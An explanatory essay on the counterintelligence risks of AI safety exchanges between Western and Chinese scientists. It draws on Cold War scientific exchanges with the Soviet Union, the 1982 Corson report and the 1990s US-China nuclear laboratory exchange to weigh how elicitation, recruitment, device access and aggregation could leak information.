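# Counterintelligence risks in AI safety exchanges between Western and Chinese scientists

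## What the exchanges are and what an intelligence service could gain from them

AI scientists from China and Western countries meet to discuss how to keep advanced AI systems from causing disasters. They hold unofficial dialogues, sign joint statements, write papers together and sometimes do research together. Any of these activities counts as a safety exchange if its stated purpose is to make AI safer.

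Some US officials and legislators see the exchanges as a problem for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and preventing information gathering and recruitment by foreign intelligence services. They fear that Chinese intelligence uses the contacts to collect technical secrets, learn how far Western laboratories have got, or find people to recruit. Defenders of the exchanges answer that discussing safety gives a rival little it could not get more easily elsewhere, and that the West learns from the discussions too. The dispute is hard to settle in general because a conference dinner and a shared code repository expose very different information.

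### Forms of exchange

Diplomats classify meetings by whom the participants represent. In track I meetings, they represent their governments. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, for example, the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. In track II dialogues, participants speak only for themselves. A center at Tsinghua University in Beijing has long held such talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. Track 1.5 dialogues also include some officials, such as a serving diplomat who joins a workshop of professors.

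Other exchanges produce joint documents or involve travel. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, co-wrote a 2024 article on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science* with Western scientists. A joint research agenda lists open problems that both sides think worth solving, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Visits range from a conference trip to a long stay in a laboratory. In June 2024, Western and Chinese researchers appeared on the same safety panel at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research center.

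Signing a public statement reveals almost nothing beyond the statement itself. A research agenda shows what each side considers unsolved, and joint research brings people close to each other's code and machines.

### What a collector might want

The most valuable single object in an AI laboratory is probably a file of model weights, the numbers, set during training, that encode what the model can do. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, too many for anyone to pass on in conversation, and no scientist needs to bring them to a workshop. A thief needs access to a machine that holds the file, either directly or through an account.

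Algorithmic secrets are much easier to transfer. These are unpublished methods or findings that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Some are short enough for a listener with the right background to memorize, such as the finding that a certain kind of training data stopped helping beyond a certain size.

Safety researchers work close to such secrets because some safety techniques are dual-use, meaning that they also make a system more capable or useful. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. This makes the model easier to steer and therefore more useful to developers and customers. The brief adds that safety-motivated work on interpretability, the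 study of what happens inside a model, seems to have helped researchers build systems that handle longer texts. Both examples come from published research, so nobody needed a dialogue to learn of them, but they show why a "safety only" rule does not by itself prevent capabilities diffusion, the spread of know-how for building more powerful AI.

Exchanges can also reveal a laboratory's progress, including how far it has got, what worked, what failed and what comes next. Participants can give this away without describing a method. If someone mentions that a company has started red teaming (attacking its own model to find flaws) for a particular dangerous capability, the others may infer that the company's systems are close to having it, as Guest and Williams point out. News that a developer has suddenly tightened its precautions can have a similar effect. Emphasis can also be revealing, since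 people who keep returning to AI-enabled cyberattacks may have seen something in an unreleased model, but the listener's inference can easily be wrong.

A rival who knows such things can avoid dead ends and invest where the other side is weak. Guest and Williams also worry that a government less uncertain about its opponent's abilities might act more boldly. They are less sure that disclosure would speed up a race between developers. The formal models they review give conflicting results. In an earlier model, more disclosure always increases the danger, while in a later one it does so only when a small lead greatly raises the chance of finishing first.

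Guest and Williams propose choosing topics that need no unpublished information. Participants can compare regulations, discuss how companies should test models before release, or discuss the implications of published research. Guest and Williams acknowledge that conversations about risk would be more productive if people could cite what they had seen in unreleased systems, which makes it harder to defend the dialogues as both harmless and highly informative.

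### Four routes

Guest and Williams consider only what discussing a meeting's agenda might reveal. They deliberately leave out the possibility that attending makes a person easier to spy on. Training material from US security agencies covers that risk. The agencies write mostly for defense contractors and universities, so the material doesn't fit AI safety workshops perfectly, but the methods it describes are general.

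**Elicitation** is drawing specific information from someone through conversation that seems ordinary. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) describes the technique in a leaflet, *Elicitation* (2021). The elicitor decides beforehand what to find out and prefers a setting away from the target's workplace, perhaps with drinks. Feigning ignorance works well on academics, who are used to teaching. The elicitor may also make a false statement to invite correction, or share a small confidence ("I shouldn't tell you this") so that the target feels obliged to share one in return. In bracketing, the elicitor offers a range instead of asking for a number. If the elicitor says that a system's reach must be somewhere between 10 and 15 kilometers, an expert may reply that it is at the high end, and the elicitor then offers the next expert a narrower range. A request to review a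 paper can also draw out information, because the reviewer may use unpublished work to correct it.

Scientists at an innocent workshop also correct each other, trade results and ask colleagues to read drafts. DCSA acknowledges that elicitation is hard to tell from friendly conversation. *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), from DCSA's training center, CDSE, lists an invitation to submit a paper to an international conference as a possible sign of "academic solicitation". That sign fits nearly every working scientist, so it does little to help identify spies.

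**Spotting and later recruitment.** An intelligence service can also use a meeting to find someone to recruit later, even if that person discloses nothing useful at the time. In the usual recruitment sequence, as CDSE describes it, an intelligence officer first spots and assesses people, looking at what they know, whom they know and whether gambling, drinking, an affair or money trouble might offer leverage. The prospect of high-level access later can be enough, so a doctoral student bound for a leading AI company would be of interest. The officer then develops the relationship through meetings that grow more private and harder for others to notice. By the time the officer asks for help, the recruit is probably emotionally attached, and the officer may appeal to money, conviction or fear.

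The first contact may come from a student, scholar or businessperson rather than an intelligence officer. US agencies call such people "non-traditional collectors" when they gather information for a foreign state, knowingly or not. This route is especially hard to assess afterwards because if a recruit copies files three years after a conference, the conference may never appear in the court record.

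An intelligence service could use an exchange to gain access to devices, code or facilities. The US Center for Development of Security Excellence (CDSE) warns of telephone monitoring and hotel room intrusions at conferences, and of visitors to a facility who wander off, join the delegation at the last minute or ask about matters outside the agreed scope. *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), the US government's lead counterintelligence office, advises academics to clear sensitive data from laptops and phones before they travel and never to leave a device unattended. In joint research, an intelligence service could also gain access through shared repositories and user accounts.

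Access to devices and laboratories is the only route by which an exchange could plausibly lead to the theft of model weights, for instance through a traveler's laptop that holds credentials for a company's servers. It is also the easiest route to restrict, because using a clean laptop and meeting in a hotel instead of touring the laboratory remove much of the opportunity.

**Aggregation.** DCSA warns that pieces of information, even unclassified ones, can add up over a long period to what an adversary wanted to know. An invented example shows how this might work for an AI laboratory. In March an engineer there complains at a dinner in Singapore that no chips will be free until June. In April a colleague on a panel in Geneva asks several people how they would test a model that works alone for two weeks. A third researcher, asked over coffee whether models now write a tenth or a half of the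 training text, says "more than that". In May a fourth cancels all travel for the autumn. None of them has revealed a secret, but somebody who collects all four details can guess that a large training run starts in June, that it relies mainly on machine-written text, and that the laboratory hopes to have a model able to work unsupervised for weeks by the autumn.

Telling participants to keep secrets does not stop an intelligence service from piecing together their harmless remarks, because no single participant sees everything the service has collected. But the same reasoning applies to every job advertisement, published paper and social media post, which an analyst can collect without meeting anyone. This risk therefore depends on how much the exchange adds to that material.

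### The position of Chinese participants

Most Chinese scientists in these exchanges work for institutions with close ties to the state. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research institutes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of the ministry's institutes also works for the military industry. Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and professors often advise the leadership.

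These ties are the counterintelligence problem, but they are also a reason for Western scientists to go if they want Beijing to take a particular AI risk seriously. Academics are one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders.

Chinese participants are also subject to the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which China's legislature passed in June 2017 and amended in 2018. Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation from Tanner, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, 2017).

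Readers of the law disagree about its reach. Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese security policy, reads it broadly, arguing that earlier legislation obliged citizens mainly to help prevent espionage against China, whereas this law obliges them to help China's own services gather intelligence. Article 14 lets the agencies demand that help. The law does not define "intelligence work" or state a right to refuse. It punishes obstruction with up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution, but does not make clear whether refusal alone counts. The US government takes a similar view. According to NCSC's *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023), the law creates "affirmative" legal duties to give Chinese intelligence access or cooperation.

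Others read China's National Intelligence Law more narrowly, and parts of the text support them. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights. Article 11 requires the agencies to collect information about foreign-backed acts that endanger China's security, which sounds more like catching spies than acquiring technology. The law also sets penalties for obstructing intelligence work but specifies none for failing to assist it. But Article 2 counts economic and social development among the interests that intelligence work protects, and Article 10 lets the agencies operate abroad by whatever means they need. The narrow reading is possible, but it relies heavily on a few clauses.

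The wording of Article 7 may matter less than this argument suggests. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's National China Centre, argues that the law confirmed an existing practice. Chinese citizens already found it hard to refuse such demands before 2017 because of where power lies in the country, not because of any statute. The Government of Canada, in *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, also describes the law as codifying what the services already did. Carlsson adds that the law covers Chinese citizens living abroad, and that people without Chinese citizenship can be pressured through relatives or property in China. On either reading of Article 7, then, a scientist in Beijing would find it hard to refuse if state security officers asked for an account of last week's workshop.

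All of this shows that Chinese scientists are exposed to pressure, but it is not evidence that a given scientist gathers information for the state or has ever been asked to. NCSC stresses that its concern is with China's government, ruling party and intelligence services, and that Chinese people and Chinese Americans are often their victims. Singer and colleagues judge that the experts the new association has brought forward appear genuinely worried about catastrophic AI risks. Scientists who are sincerely worried may still have to answer questions after returning home. It is sensible for Western participants to assume that the Chinese state may hear whatever they say in an exchange, and they can do so without suspecting the scientists they meet.

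### Questions for each case

Seven cases, running from Cold War exchanges with Soviet scientists to the official US-China talks on AI in 2026, allow a test of the fears and the reassurances against events. Each calls for the same questions:

- What did the participants share?
- What could an intelligence service have collected from it?
- What loss is on record?
- By which route did the loss occur?
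- What did each side learn from the other?

Agency warnings mostly describe what an intelligence service could have collected, which does not show what it did collect. A lack of known cases is also only weak evidence that nothing was taken, because successful espionage often stays hidden. An employee who copies files at a desk in California does the same damage whether or not the company sends anyone to a dialogue, so such a theft counts against safety exchanges only if an exchange helped bring it about.

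## Scientific exchange with the Soviet Union and the 1982 Corson report

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that visiting Soviet scientists were collecting secrets for Soviet intelligence, much as some now fear of Chinese scientists. The dispute is unusually well documented. A panel that included members with high security clearances questioned the intelligence agencies about actual losses, and three years later the US government published figures from inside the Soviet collection system.

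### How the exchanges fell under suspicion

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union declassified part of their research on nuclear fusion, and in July 1959 their national academies of sciences agreed to exchange visitors and hold joint symposia. Contact grew quickly during the détente of the early 1970s. The two governments signed eleven agreements on science and technology between 1972 and 1974, according to Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*.

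By then the Pentagon was worried about fields such as microelectronics, where basic physics was increasingly done alongside the development of production "recipes" that Soviet industry badly wanted. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments recommended that export controls concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how instead of finished products. Because people carry know-how largely in their heads, this recommendation drew attention to visiting scientists.

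Relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In February 1980 the US government told the organizers of a conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage, that they needed an export license to admit scientists from communist countries. The same month it refused eight Soviet scientists visas for a meeting on fusion. In 1982 Pentagon officials warned speakers at an optics symposium in San Diego, some only days beforehand, that their unclassified talks might break export rules or their contracts. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 planned papers.

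Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, defended this policy in a letter to the journal *Science*, which the CIA circulated as *Scientific Exchanges and U.S. National Security* (1982). In one exchange program, he wrote, the Americans sent young students, mostly in the humanities, while the Soviet side sent experienced technical people, some from closed military institutes. His best example was S. A. Gubin, who came to a leading American university in 1976 to study the technology of fuel-air explosives, which spread a cloud of fuel and ignite it. Gubin's professor advised the US Navy on such weapons. Gubin also ordered many documents on the subject from a US government information service, and according to Carlucci he then went home to develop fuel-air weapons.

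Carlucci was answering William Carey, the executive officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Carey had argued that Americans learned from the contacts how good Soviet research was in fields such as metallurgy and theoretical physics, and that secrecy would weaken American military power by cutting scientists off from each other's results.

### What the Corson panel found

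The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, appointed a panel under Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, to examine the dispute. The panel published its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, in 1982. The CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and an interagency committee on technology transfer briefed all the members at the secret level. Six members with the highest clearances, including the chemist John Deutch and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, held further meetings with the intelligence agencies.

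The panel agreed with officials that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of militarily useful American technology. But it found a "strong consensus" that universities and open scientific communication had contributed very little of it. None of the well-documented serious losses the panel knew of had involved open scientific communication. The agencies could not identify specific damage to national security from information obtained from American academic sources.

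The panel's estimate of the proportions came from Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director. He believed that Soviet and East European intelligence services had acquired about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology, and that legal purchases and publications accounted for most of the rest. In his Senate testimony, *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982), he said that "only a small percentage" came from direct technical exchanges between scientists and students, but he gave no figure. The panel's six cleared members agreed with him.

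*Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) describes what the agencies had caught visitors doing. Some had studied subjects outside their agreed field, spent suspiciously long in the library, or tried to evade limits on their travel. The most serious cases were clearly espionage, such as leaving material at a secret drop or trying to examine secure containers. Deutch and colleagues found some of the milder signs unconvincing, because excessive library use would make most American researchers suspects on their own campuses.

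They also report that the interagency committee that screened proposed visits formally reviewed only about 7 percent of programs and judged about a third of those to pose a significant problem, or roughly 2 in every 100 programs screened. In those cases, the government usually asked for changes to the program or itinerary, and the visit went ahead.

The agencies worried most about know-how, the practical skill that scientists rarely write down. A visitor can read a theory in a journal, but learning to make a process work may take months in a lab with people who already know how. The agencies therefore worried more about long stays in which visitors took an active part in research than about conferences.

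The National Academies panel acknowledged that its evidence was weak. It divided a harmful transfer into four steps: a foreign state tries to get information, obtains it, absorbs it into its own technology and becomes militarily stronger as a result. The agencies knew a lot about the attempts but much less about the later steps. The interagency committee on technology transfer had begun its work only in late 1981. Apart from screening visitors, intelligence efforts had not focused on open communication, because other channels looked larger. The panel wrote that readers could interpret its failure to find damage in different ways.

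The Corson report found that information also flowed west. Americans who took part in the exchanges had supplied significant intelligence on Soviet military technology, according to Deutch and colleagues. More information still went east than west, as expected given that American science was ahead in most fields. Exchanges between senior scientists were considerably more balanced than those between less skilled people, although the Soviets prepared their visitors, which may still have given them some advantage.

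### When to restrict research

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
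- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If research met all four criteria and would demonstrably lead to military products soon, the panel thought the government should consider classifying it. In the remaining gray area, contracts could bar citizens of designated countries from particular government-funded projects. They could also give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but the university would still decide whether to publish.

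The panel wanted the host country to choose at least half the visitors in exchanges between the two academies, based on their publications. It also wanted the agreement to let either side cancel if the other sent different people or used the program for intelligence. It proposed excluding militarily sensitive fields from the program that had brought Gubin and reserving some of that program's places for fields in which the two countries were roughly equal.

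### The CIA's acquisition papers

In April 1982, the CIA had given a darker account of the same visitors in *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). According to the CIA, many were experts connected with classified work at home, and from the beginning they had nearly always proposed research with direct military uses in fields where Soviet technology was weak. The fields that interested them included artificial intelligence. In each of the previous two years, the CIA judged more than a third of the 50 proposals in one program for graduate students and young faculty "completely unacceptable" because of what the United States might lose.

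Yet the CIA also wrote that intelligence services had obtained the "overwhelming majority" of the militarily significant technology. Its most detailed example did not involve science exchanges. William Bell, a radar engineer at an American defense company, befriended a neighbor who shared his interest in sports. The neighbor was a Polish intelligence officer working under cover at a trading firm. Bell had money troubles, and over three years he sold the officer more than twenty highly classified weapons reports for $110,000.

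A much more detailed update, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, followed in September 1985. It was unsigned, but the CIA probably wrote it, because Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told a correspondent in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the "graphics and style" might look familiar.

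According to the update, designers in twelve Soviet industries asked for foreign equipment or documents, and the Military Industrial Commission compiled their requests into a list. Entries often included a priority, a spending limit and the agency that should collect the item. Some named the Western company, or even the person, that held it. One asked for technical documents on IBM's 370 computer, which Soviet engineers were copying. The commission set aside about half a billion rubles a year for such purchases. Between 1976 and 1980, collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests.

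The number of American academic centers on Soviet target lists rose from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Collectors for the military program mostly wanted applied technology and engineering from these centers, rather than basic research. The lists also named at least 35 conferences around the world. According to Soviet evaluations, papers from an international radar conference helped improve circuit designs for satellite and aircraft radars, and other meetings helped with fiber optics and target detection.

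The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees responsible for science and foreign economic relations handled most of the open and academic collection. Together they accounted for about 20 percent of all fulfilled requests, but only about 5 percent of those that Soviet officials rated most significant. The intelligence services and their East European partners accounted for about 90 percent of the most significant ones.

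### Where the accounts conflict

The Corson panel and the CIA largely agree on how much technology the Soviet Union acquired through each main channel. People who cite the panel against the CIA are relying partly on the CIA's own judgment, since the estimate that scientific exchange accounted for a "small percentage" was Inman's. A later report from the National Academies named espionage, illegal diversion of goods and legal sales as the three primary channels, and did not include scientific exchange.

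Some of the apparent conflict comes from counting different things. Both figures can be true because the "more than a third" judged unacceptable refers to 50 technical proposals a year in a program that Soviet intelligence used heavily, while the "roughly 2 in every 100" judged a significant problem refers to all the programs the government screened. The target lists show what Soviet designers wanted but not what they got. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concedes that, even for the universities that appeared most often, there was little data showing that particular visiting scientists had orders to collect for military projects.

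The 5 percent figure covers everything three organizations collected, including published material and information from business meetings, which inflates it as a measure of what came through exchanges. But it excludes what the KGB and GRU (Soviet military intelligence) collected, which counts toward the 90 percent. KGB officers sometimes posed as exchange participants, and the two agencies did most of the collecting at the conferences in the update, so the figure may instead be too low.

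Carlucci and the CIA disagreed with the Corson panel over Gubin's case. They inferred that his visit had helped Soviet weapons work because he was a weapons specialist who studied with a professor in a relevant field and then returned to weapons work. The panel wanted evidence of a benefit to an identifiable Soviet weapon and found none for any visitor. The panel's standard is better for measuring loss, but the secrecy of weapons programs means that it could rarely be met. Some of what Gubin took home was unclassified material that the government sold to anyone, but what he learned from working with his professor is harder to dismiss.

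The conference evidence, published three years after the panel reported, weakens the panel's conclusion because it shows that Soviet officials recorded benefits from open scientific meetings. The benefits were modest, though. By Soviet estimates, the conferences saved about 100 person-years of research. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter alone probably saved more than a thousand.

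The panel may also have been right about the past but less reliable about the future. Inman warned that universities could become a bigger target if the government succeeded in stopping Soviet espionage (*Hearing considers impact of secrecy proposals on science*, Science News, 1982). The panel thought it was too early to judge his warning, but the longer target lists later gave it some support.

### The directive that kept basic research open

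President Reagan settled much of the policy question on 21 September 1985, the month the Pentagon published the update, by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It states that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Under the directive, the government should classify federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories if national security requires control, and otherwise impose no restrictions beyond those already in US law.

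The directive's approach was simpler than the Corson scheme, which had allowed a narrow gray area between open and classified work. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose owners ordinarily withhold the results for commercial or security reasons.

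NSDD-189 remains the reference point for US policy on open research. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that it was still in force, and US export rules exempt fundamental research. Later governments have mostly left the directive in place and added other rules. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 told funding agencies to require researchers to disclose foreign positions and support. Such rules govern who does the research and which ties they must disclose, but leave the published results open.

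The directive offers good protection to a professor in California who discusses a published paper with a colleague from Beijing, but none to a company engineer who mentions an unpublished training result at the same meeting.

### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

The Soviet scientists in these disputes came to learn about American science in general. In another case, the United States wanted its rival to have a particular technology, the permissive action link. This is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code, so a thief or a disobedient officer cannot set it off. The Kennedy administration began fitting these locks to American weapons in Europe in the early 1960s.

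An unauthorized Soviet launch would have endangered Americans, so Washington had reason to want Soviet weapons to have locks like its own. It shared the idea largely by discussing it openly. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech in Michigan and encouraged other countries to take similar precautions.

This revealed little sensitive information. Soviet engineers could understand the principle of a coded switch in the arming circuit and build their own version without seeing an American warhead or knowing American codes. Knowing that the American switches existed did not help anyone unlock one, and such a switch does not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate.

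China and Pakistan did not get the same help. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), this was partly because American experts lacked the earlier contact with their Chinese and Pakistani counterparts that they had had with the Soviets. This hindered cooperation even though circumstances tended to favor sharing. American policymakers also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan's military to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which might raise the overall danger.

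It is hard to know how much the earlier contact mattered, because there are only three countries to compare and they differed in other ways. American locks had grown more sophisticated since the 1960s and sat deeper inside the weapon, so advice on fitting one could reveal details of warhead design. Pakistan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the United States to help countries without recognized nuclear status make or acquire nuclear weapons, an obstacle that did not apply to China.

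RAND uses the case to argue for contact with Chinese AI experts now, but on nontechnical subjects such as incident reporting, because many AI safety techniques, unlike a simple lock, are dual-use.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The National Academies' Corson panel could recommend openness partly because the most sensitive work had other protections. Most research of near-term military relevance was done under government contract, so the government could classify it or negotiate limits in advance. The panel pointed out that industry had commercial reasons to keep valuable results from competitors. A physicist visiting a university usually had little access to either military or commercial secrets.

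At a frontier AI company, only the commercial protection normally applies. The company decides who gets access to its unpublished methods and how thoroughly to vet those people, and its employees may attend the same safety workshops as university researchers. The panel's reassuring evidence comes from campuses, so it applies to AI exchanges mainly when the participants are academics discussing published work. Bell is a closer comparison for company staff, because he had access to what the other side wanted and a social acquaintance was enough to begin his recruitment.

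China is also better placed than the Soviet Union was to use what it learns. The panel had conflicting evidence on how well Soviet industry absorbed foreign technology, and the CIA thought that industry was weakest at turning designs into products. According to RAND, Chinese companies already build some of the world's most advanced AI systems. A short hint about a training method could therefore be useful to them within weeks.

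The panel's four conditions still help in deciding which information to withhold. An unpublished training method at a leading company would clearly meet the first, since such methods can go from idea to product in months. It would often meet the second, because it is a dual-use production technique. The near-term military benefit is harder to judge and varies by method. The last condition distinguishes most clearly between methods. A method that Chinese laboratories have already published, or could find in the open literature, fails this condition, and a ban on discussing it would protect nothing. If only one or two American companies know the method, the condition is met, and their employees have good reason to keep it out of a safety exchange.

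## The nuclear laboratory exchange with China, 1994 to 1999

In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists worked together on guarding nuclear material and checking whether countries obey arms-control treaties. The program is probably the closest precedent for AI safety exchanges with China, because its stated purpose was safety and many participants knew secrets that the other country wanted. The program stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

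### How the exchange began

The program grew out of personal contacts. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, first visited the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1978. Over the next sixteen years he introduced the laboratory's scientists to people in China's nuclear weapons program. This account comes from *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped to found the exchange and still defends it.

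In February 1994 Yang brought a group of Chinese weapons officials to Los Alamos. They also visited Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American weapons laboratories. Hecker traveled to China in March and October. The Soviet collapse had just put the security of Soviet nuclear material in doubt, and he wanted to find out whether China had a similar problem.

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, wrote to the Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, asking it to set up scientific contacts with China on arms control and nonproliferation. Prindle, who managed China projects at Sandia, one of the laboratories, dates the program from that letter in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). In January 1995 the directors of the three American laboratories sent a proposal to the China Academy of Engineering Physics,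 which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the academy accepted it.

*The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) explains the American motives for the exchange. The US government wanted China to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, which it did in 1996, and worried that Chinese organizations were supplying Pakistan's nuclear program. China had also missed decades of arms-control talks in which American and Soviet weapons scientists took part. At the program's peak, the American budget paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory, and each country covered its own costs. Di Capua was the Livermore physicist responsible for Chinese affairs, so he too was defending his own work.

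### What the scientists did together

The two sides held workshops in 1996 and 1997 to find topics for joint projects. In one project, Livermore, Los Alamos and an academy institute in Beijing compared computer models that use weather data and downwind readings to estimate what a nuclear explosion released. At a workshop in August 1997, American scientists explained how they help their government decide which nuclear exports to block. Eighteen people from the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan, traveled 28 hours to attend.

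The main event was a joint demonstration that opened on 21 July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body near Beijing. It showed Chinese officials and plant managers a complete system for protecting, controlling and accounting for nuclear material. Protection keeps intruders out, control limits who can handle the material, and accounting shows whether any is missing. The scientists installed the system in a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. The Chinese provided the room, the material and instruments that measure it without damaging it. The Americans provided sensors, a computer display for alarms and entry control, and accounting software. Scientists from both countries also wrote a bilingual primer on the subject.

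Like the coded locks of the 1960s, a system that detects missing plutonium was fairly safe to share.

China turned down at least one proposal for security reasons. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly analyzing the seismic signals from mining blasts, so that monitors of the test ban could tell the blasts apart from nuclear explosions. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined. According to Prindle, it feared the work might inadvertently reveal how powerful past Chinese tests had been.

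### Limits on the contacts

The organizers anticipated security risks from the beginning. Those Di Capua lists include espionage, illegal technology transfer and the possibility that the academy would use meetings to identify American experts to target.

A group of officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments, the arms-control agency and the White House had to approve every topic. A steering committee, with one member from each laboratory, handled all dealings with the Chinese side. The US embassy in Beijing approved each trip. Counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, warned American scientists about elicitation and questioned them when they came home. Because the same office questioned many travelers, it had some chance of noticing a pattern in their hosts' questions that no single traveler could see.

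American delegations traveled as a group, brought their own interpreters and booked their own hotels. They spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. At the laboratories, Chinese visitors had to stay out of areas where classified work took place, except the director's office, which they could enter for protocol.

Hecker had wanted the program to include basic science and the safety of the weapons themselves, but the State Department confined it to nonproliferation and safeguards for nuclear material. He complains that the Americans therefore lost their close ties with Chinese weapons designers, the people they knew least about.

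### What the Cox committee alleged

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. In October the committee extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. It finished a classified report in January 1999, and a public version followed in May.

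The House Select Committee set out its case about the laboratories in *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), alleging that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. These included the W-88, the most advanced, which arms submarine-launched missiles. Much of the public evidence came from a "walk-in", a person who volunteers information to an intelligence service. In 1995 this person gave the CIA a secret Chinese document with design information on the W-88. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in, for reasons that remain unclear, but its analysts judged that the document contained real American design information.

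The committee's own dates and descriptions separate most of the alleged losses from the exchange:

| What China allegedly obtained | When | Route, as far as disclosed | Connection with the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design information on the W-70, a neutron bomb warhead | Late 1970s | From Livermore, where the FBI's suspect worked | None; it came too early |
| Research on miniature fusion explosions | 1985 | Peter Lee, a Los Alamos researcher, lecturing in China | None; it came too early |
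| Design information on the W-88 | Between 1984 and 1992 | Unknown | None; it came too early |
| Information on four other warheads | Before 1995 | Unknown | Very unlikely; workshops began in 1996 |
| More neutron bomb technology | Reported in 1996 | A weapons laboratory, no details | Unknown |
| Warhead information too secret to identify | Mid-1990s | A weapons laboratory, no details | Unknown |
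| Research on detecting submarines | 1997 | Peter Lee, by then at a defense contractor, lecturing in Beijing | None stated |
| A hint about a nuclear weapons problem | Not disclosed | An American scientist lecturing in China | Direct, if it happened after 1994 |

The W-88 loss, which caused most of the alarm, happened at least two years before the program began. It could have happened through visits in the 1980s, but the committee published no evidence that it did.

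Peter Lee's case shows the risk of scientific visits. In 1985 he answered questions and drew diagrams for Chinese weapons scientists about a technique for studying nuclear explosions in miniature. In May 1997 he told an audience in Beijing how to find a vessel's wake in radar data, then tore up the image he had shown them. He pleaded guilty in December 1997 to passing on the 1985 information and to falsifying reports of his contacts with Chinese nationals. The committee believed that China had won him over by appealing to his ego and his ethnicity. Some of his 1997 audience worked for the academy, but the committee did not claim that he traveled under the exchange program or its controls.

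The committee also reported a more relevant case, which it did not date. During a laboratory exchange in China, Chinese scientists pressed an American scientist for the solution to a problem in nuclear weapons work. The American knew exactly which parts of the subject were classified, but offered an analogy instead of refusing to answer. The Chinese scientists understood at once, and the American realized that the analogy had given away too much. No documents were involved, so a search of the American's luggage would not have detected the disclosure.

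The committee also described a general method in which Chinese scientists would display their knowledge of American work to "prime the pump", hoping that the Americans would add to it. Banquets, alcohol and persistent technical questions helped. According to the committee, American scientists had given away useful information this way, but the government kept its other examples secret.

The committee and Di Capua seem to give very different accounts of security. The Energy Department's new counterintelligence director reported in November 1998 that the department's program did not meet minimal standards and had no means of reviewing thousands of foreign visitors. In one case the committee examined, laboratory scientists met foreign colleagues at a Holiday Inn in Albuquerque to get around their own security rules. Both accounts may be accurate, because Di Capua was writing about a closely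 supervised program with a handful of staff, while the director was judging the whole department.

### What the intelligence agencies concluded

In April 1999, a month before the public version of the Cox report, the U.S. intelligence community published its *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. According to the findings, China had obtained classified information on American nuclear weapons by espionage, and this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. Outside experts led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it in an *Introductory Note from the Review Panel*.

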